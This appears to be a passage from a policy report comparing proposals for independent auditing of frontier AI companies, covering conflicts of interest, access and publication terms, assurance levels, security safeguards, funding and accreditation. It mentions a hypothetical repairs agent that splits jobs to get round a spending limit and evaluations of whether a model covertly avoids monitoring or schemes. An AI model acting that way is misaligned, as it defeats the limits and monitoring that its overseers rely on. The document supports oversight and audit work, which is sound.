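
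*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examines the clauses on independence. Section 2.2 prohibits the company under review from having organisational or financial control over the evaluator. Section 2.4 requires the evaluator to disclose potential conflicts of interest, including any stake that a competitor holds in the evaluator. The checklist also covers whether anyone on the evaluation also works for the company or a direct competitor.

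That last question misses recent employment and job negotiations. An auditor who left the housing association in May, reviews its repairs agent in June and is negotiating to return in July could truthfully answer "no". METR gave that answer in its acceleration assessment of Anthropic, although one team member had discussed a job with the company. METR still disclosed the conflict, as the general duty in section 2.4 arguably required, so the fault lies mainly in the checklist. But a reader who looked only at the checklist would have missed the conflict. Bak-Coleman also found that the checklist for the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, did not show that one contributor had recently worked there.

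Access agreements could require reviewers to disclose competing interests from the previous 48 months, the period before submission that the scientific journal PNAS treats as relevant. This requirement would not exclude former employees, who may understand a company's systems better than anyone else available.

Another gap in Section 2.2 is that it covers control by the company under review but not by its rivals. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's embedded assessors. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar Goodfire from assessing OpenAI. There is no evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire, but a rival could gain from a harsh report on the company under review.

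### Terms for access, payment and publication

In September 2026, more than 100 researchers and organisation leaders signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter sets out conditions for assessors who work inside AI companies and cites AEF-1 as an example of the terms the signatories want companies to adopt, but a contract would have to fill in several details.

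| Term | What the signatories want | What a contract would still have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | No leading AI company owns or governs the evaluator or has other significant business with it; the evaluator keeps full editorial control | Whether a minority stake counts as ownership |
| Payment | No payment or reward depends on the findings; funding continues after an unflattering report | Who provides the money |
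| Access | The systems, data, tools and offices that senior staff use for similar risk assessments, and private conversations with relevant staff; exceptions for sensitive data about customers and other third parties | Which employees count as comparable |
| Publication | Findings and evidence, after redactions to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety | How many days the company has, and who settles disputes |
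| Disclosure of limits | The methods, the kind of access and the broader terms of the review | Whether to list refused requests |

The independence condition covers all leading AI companies, so it largely closes the gap Bak-Coleman found (section 2.2). The publication condition is much stricter than the terms of METR's acceleration assessment, which let Anthropic redact any non-public information. Even under this condition, Anthropic might have argued that the same redactions protected critical intellectual property. The list of permitted reasons would therefore help most if someone other than the company decided whether a reason applied.

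Disclosing the limits of a review can be difficult too. METR had the right to say whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether the findings depended significantly on the removed material. But some of the redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect. Reviewers and companies could reduce this problem by agreeing on neutral descriptions of the evidence before the review starts, when neither knows which items will prove embarrassing.

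The signatories also want protection against retaliation, including lawsuits, for evaluators who reach unflattering conclusions. This would do little to stop a company from never inviting a critical reviewer back. The company does not have to give a reason, and the reviewer would struggle to prove why it did so. Bak-Coleman criticizes AEF-1 partly because it cannot address companies using future access as leverage in this way.

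### Four levels of assurance

Readers need to know how much confidence a review deserves, even when the access agreement has good terms. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 proposal led by AVERI, defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). These differ from the access levels AL1 to AL3, which describe what a reviewer can open. An auditor could have deep access for a few days and still be unable to offer much assurance.

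| Level | How the auditor works | What the auditor can conclude | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Audits a system for a limited time, relying heavily on information from the company | Mainly whether that system has certain properties | The best existing practice; recommended for all leading developers |
| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information and relies less on the company's statements | How well the company manages risk more broadly | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
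| AAL-3 | Takes fewer assumptions for granted across the company's systems and processes | Similar conclusions with greater confidence | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Verifies continuously, with methods meant to withstand deception | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters to the findings | Not yet feasible |

The evidence could include model internals, training processes, governance records, staff interviews and how a company divides its computing power. Anthropic dropped the last of these from METR's review partway through. An auditor who needed that evidence for a higher level could report a lower level if the company withdrew it, which would give the company a reason to keep its original promise.

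The proposal suggests either showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on site and under a strict non-disclosure agreement, or having an AI system summarise it. The first option is safer for the quality of the audit. In *AuditBench*, summaries led investigators to overlook faults that they might have found by questioning the model themselves.

AAL-4 is very demanding because an auditor would have to detect false records, missing records and undisclosed systems. Much technical work remains even for a single model, as AVERI's own enclave test of Gemini had no published check that the tested weights matched the public model's.

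An audit with a closing date may be accurate on the day it ends but misleading a week later, because companies keep changing their models and software. Under the proposal, reviewers should therefore also state the conditions under which each conclusion holds, and the conclusion should expire when those conditions change. If reviewers approved the repairs agent's spending check on 15 June and the association rewrote the agent's instructions on 20 June, the approval would lapse. Automated checks could detect such changes, and auditors could return for new releases and serious incidents.

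### Matching safeguards to access

Companies often cite security when they limit access. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) try to make that argument more specific in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*. They work with the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, and they drew on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts in all.

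The framework covers six types of access, ranging from sending queries to using model internals, training data, test data and computing infrastructure. For each type, it rates the potential severity of seven security risks. These ratings guide the choice of technical, procedural or contractual safeguards, and the framework assigns responsibility for each safeguard to the developer, the evaluator or both.

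The seven risks apply very unevenly to a reviewer who only reads transcripts. The examples and safeguards below illustrate the approach.

| Risk | What it could mean for transcripts | A suitable safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Very little, since transcripts do not contain weights | Keep the weights on a separate system |
| Capability reconstruction | A rival trains its own model on the raw reasoning | Let reviewers read on the company's machines, and limit copying |
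| Model manipulation | Very little, if reviewers cannot change the model | Give read-only access |
| Jailbreak or safety bypass | A transcript reveals a prompt that gets round the model's safeguards | Withhold the prompt until the company fixes the weakness |
| Accidental exposure | Someone files a transcript in the wrong database, as happened at METR | Avoid copies, or set a deletion date |
| Credential compromise | An attacker steals a reviewer's login | Use named accounts and short-lived credentials |
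| Access persistence | A login still works after the review ends | Make access expire automatically, and test that it has |

A breakdown like this makes a blanket refusal harder to defend. A company worried about theft of its weights has good reason to keep them from the reviewer, but that worry does not justify withholding transcripts.

The framework is less useful for deciding how much access a review needs. All seven categories concern harm that access could cause, and none covers the harm from a review too narrow to find a dangerous fault. A company that used only the severity ratings would always find the least access safest. The ratings are only indicative, and Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that their list of risks is incomplete. Google supported the project, and developers took part in the workshops, so the framework probably reflects companies' worries well.

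Hurel and colleagues also want the field to agree on its vocabulary, which is inconsistent. Their own glossary, for instance, counts a model's activations as grey-box access, while the EU-focused access levels include them only at AL3.

### Apollo's and OpenAI's principles

OpenAI published its principles for outside assessments on 22 September 2026, and Apollo Research published its own eight days later. Apollo's principles cover embedded evaluations of scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer. The developer's own case for safety is central to both documents. Apollo wants evaluators to verify or disprove a developer's safety claims and report publicly, while OpenAI wants assessors to examine its safety cases.

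This makes a review more focused, but it gives the company considerable influence over the scope. Suppose the housing association claims that its agent never books a call-out above £200 without approval. Every booking in April could satisfy that claim, including the two £120 jobs for the same boiler. The reviewers would confirm the claim and miss the fault. They would need the right to test a better claim, such as that the agent does not get round the limit. *Frontier AI Auditing* would give them more freedom, because it lets auditors choose their own criteria and adjust the scope as problems emerge.

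GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the same month, starts with areas of risk instead. It recommends that assessments cover at least the monitoring of a company's internal agents, the security controls and permissions on those agents, and the alignment of its models, so a company could not avoid one of these subjects by making no claims about it. GovAI also recommends continuous assessments, with detailed reports at least every three months.

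OpenAI's principles give companies time to fix problems before assessors publish. This can be compatible with Apollo's emphasis on public reports if the report records both the original result and the repair. Suppose reviewers find in June that the agent splits jobs, and the association fixes it in July. An August report stating only that the spending limit works would be accurate, but it would hide months of failures from tenants, who might want to know whether anyone had checked the other limits.

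OpenAI's principles also allow companies to request redactions. A claim-based review could protect the main findings by guaranteeing that the evaluator can publish each claim, the verdict and the evaluator's confidence in that verdict. The company could still ask to remove technical details, but readers would know which claims had failed. If a claim was too sensitive to publish, the two sides could agree on a public version before the evaluator tested it.

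### Two weeks with 1,000 transcripts

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether an AI company's unreleased model, which the company's engineers use, tries to avoid monitoring. The evaluator asks for two weeks of access to 1,000 of the model's raw transcripts. The proposals would lead to different contracts for this request.

| Proposal | Access during the review | What happens afterwards |
|---|---|---|
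| AI Evaluator Forum | Any relevant records that senior risk staff can open, and private conversations with staff | The evaluator publishes findings and evidence, after limited redactions |
| *Frontier AI Auditing* | Access that fits the chosen assurance level; the scope can change if a problem emerges | The report states its level and expires when its assumptions no longer hold |
| Hurel and colleagues | Only the records the task requires, with safeguards chosen for each risk | Access ends on time |
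| Apollo Research | Evidence to test a specific claim, such as "the model does not try to avoid monitoring" | The evaluator reports publicly on whether the claim held |
| OpenAI | Evidence about the company's safety case | The company can fix problems before publication and request redactions |
| GovAI | Continuing access, in place of a single two-week visit | The evaluator reports at least quarterly and can escalate concerns |

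The biggest conflict is over how many transcripts the evaluator can reach. Under the forum's conditions, the evaluator would choose a sample of 1,000 from a much larger collection, whereas under the RUSI principle of data minimisation, the company might supply only 1,000 files. The evaluator could meet both aims by searching the whole collection on the company's machines and taking out only a few approved extracts. GovAI similarly argues that embedded assessments can combine deeper access with stronger security.

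Who picks the transcripts affects the conclusion more than exactly how many are reviewed. If the evaluator draws 1,000 at random, finds no attempts to avoid monitoring, and would have recognised any that were there, the true rate is below 0.3% with 95% confidence. If the company picks the transcripts, the same result sets no upper limit on the rate, because the company could have left out every run that contained an attempt. A random sample can also help expose tampering. If other evidence suggested that 1% of runs contained an attempt, a genuine random sample of 1,000 would include none only about once in 23,000 tries.

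Two weeks may be enough for short transcripts, since the two readers of the repairs agent's records could read 1,400 in that time. If the transcripts were as long as those from the Hugging Face attack, the evaluator would need AI readers and time to check their work. None of the six proposals gives a formula for how long that should take. The contract could let the evaluator time the review of a small sample on the first day and extend the closing date if necessary.

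The proposals would also lead to different publication dates. Suppose the evaluator finds a serious fault on the last day of access, and the company gets 90 days to fix it before the fault is published but releases the model after 30. Customers could use the model for 60 days before the public heard about the fault. The contract could prevent this by ending the publication delay on the day of release.

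Even on the best terms, this review would support only a narrow statement about one version of the model. To reach a broader conclusion, such as that the company would catch a model that avoided monitoring, reviewers would need evidence about the monitors and how staff respond to their warnings. 1,000 transcripts could not provide that evidence, which is closer to what AAL-2 requires.

### Who accredits the reviewers

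Neither a company nor the public can tell from a standard contract whether the reviewer is competent. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes an accreditation programme with several tiers and specialities, so a firm qualified to test cybersecurity would not automatically qualify to examine training. It also proposes a non-profit to oversee the auditors, modelled on the US board that supervises the auditors of listed companies. The government would approve the non-profit's standards, and the non-profit could revoke an auditor's accreditation.

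The people who know enough to set the standards often have an interest in them. The proposal's many co-authors include staff at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, all of which would be likely candidates for accreditation. Existing evaluators could set requirements that suit their own methods or keep out competitors. Government approval would provide some protection, but officials might rely on the same experts for advice.

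The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a single body to accredit and fund evaluators. Its summary says that AI safety claims "rely entirely" on companies' own tests or on assessors chosen by companies. This overstates the case for released models, which anyone with an account can test, but is close to true for unreleased ones. A clearinghouse could weaken companies' control over who reviews them. However, it would also have a lot of power over evaluators, since one that displeased it could lose both its accreditation and its income. A separate appeals body would reduce that danger.

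### Who pays

Evaluators disagree about whether to take companies' money. Apollo Research asks the organisations it reviews to pay market rates, on condition that payment never depends on the result. It also keeps staff with a financial interest in an organisation off evaluations of it. METR and Transluce have refused fees for some reviews but accepted free computing. With a fixed fee, an evaluator doesn't have to please the company to get paid for the current review, but may still want to please it to win the next contract.

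An article in Tech Policy Press proposes that the leading companies pay into a common fund. The Frontier Model Forum would bring together the founding members and supply the first money. Suppose five companies contribute equally and one leaves after a harsh report. The fund loses a fifth of its income, whereas an evaluator paid directly by that company might lose the whole contract. But if the companies also run the fund, they could favour lenient evaluators, so an independent board would have to award the grants. The companies would also have to commit their money for several years.

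Charitable funding can also create conflicts of interest. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 allows an evaluator's donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. A donor with a large stake could lose money if a report lowered the company's value, whether or not the evaluator knew about it. Adding donors' stakes, or at least those of the largest donors, to the required disclosures would be a straightforward improvement.

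### When a company refuses

AEF-1 and the September principles do not give anyone a legal right to enter a company. If the company in the example refuses to supply the 1,000 transcripts, the evaluator can publicise the refusal but cannot obtain the records. Testing a public product instead would not help much, because the model is unreleased. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends legal protection for good-faith research, which would help outsiders who test public models without permission but would not give them access to internal files.

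The proposal is meant to give AI developers financial reasons to accept audits. Governments could require audits before buying AI systems, especially for health and defence, and could require suppliers to have explicit insurance for AI risks. An insurer might then want to see an audit before setting a price. These incentives would work best for companies that sell to governments or need that insurance, and least well for a developer that kept its most capable models for internal use.

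News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits. A law that required only "an independent audit" could leave most of the access problem unsolved, because a company could hire an auditor to read its policies without showing them any transcripts. To prevent this, the law would have to specify a level of assurance or a minimum set of records.

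An access agreement would have to deal with partial refusals and delays. A company could accept the auditor and supply 1,000 transcripts but withhold the monitoring logs, or it could answer requests late. The agreement could treat silence after two working days as a refusal, extend the closing date by the length of any delay, and let the auditor publish a list of what the company withheld.
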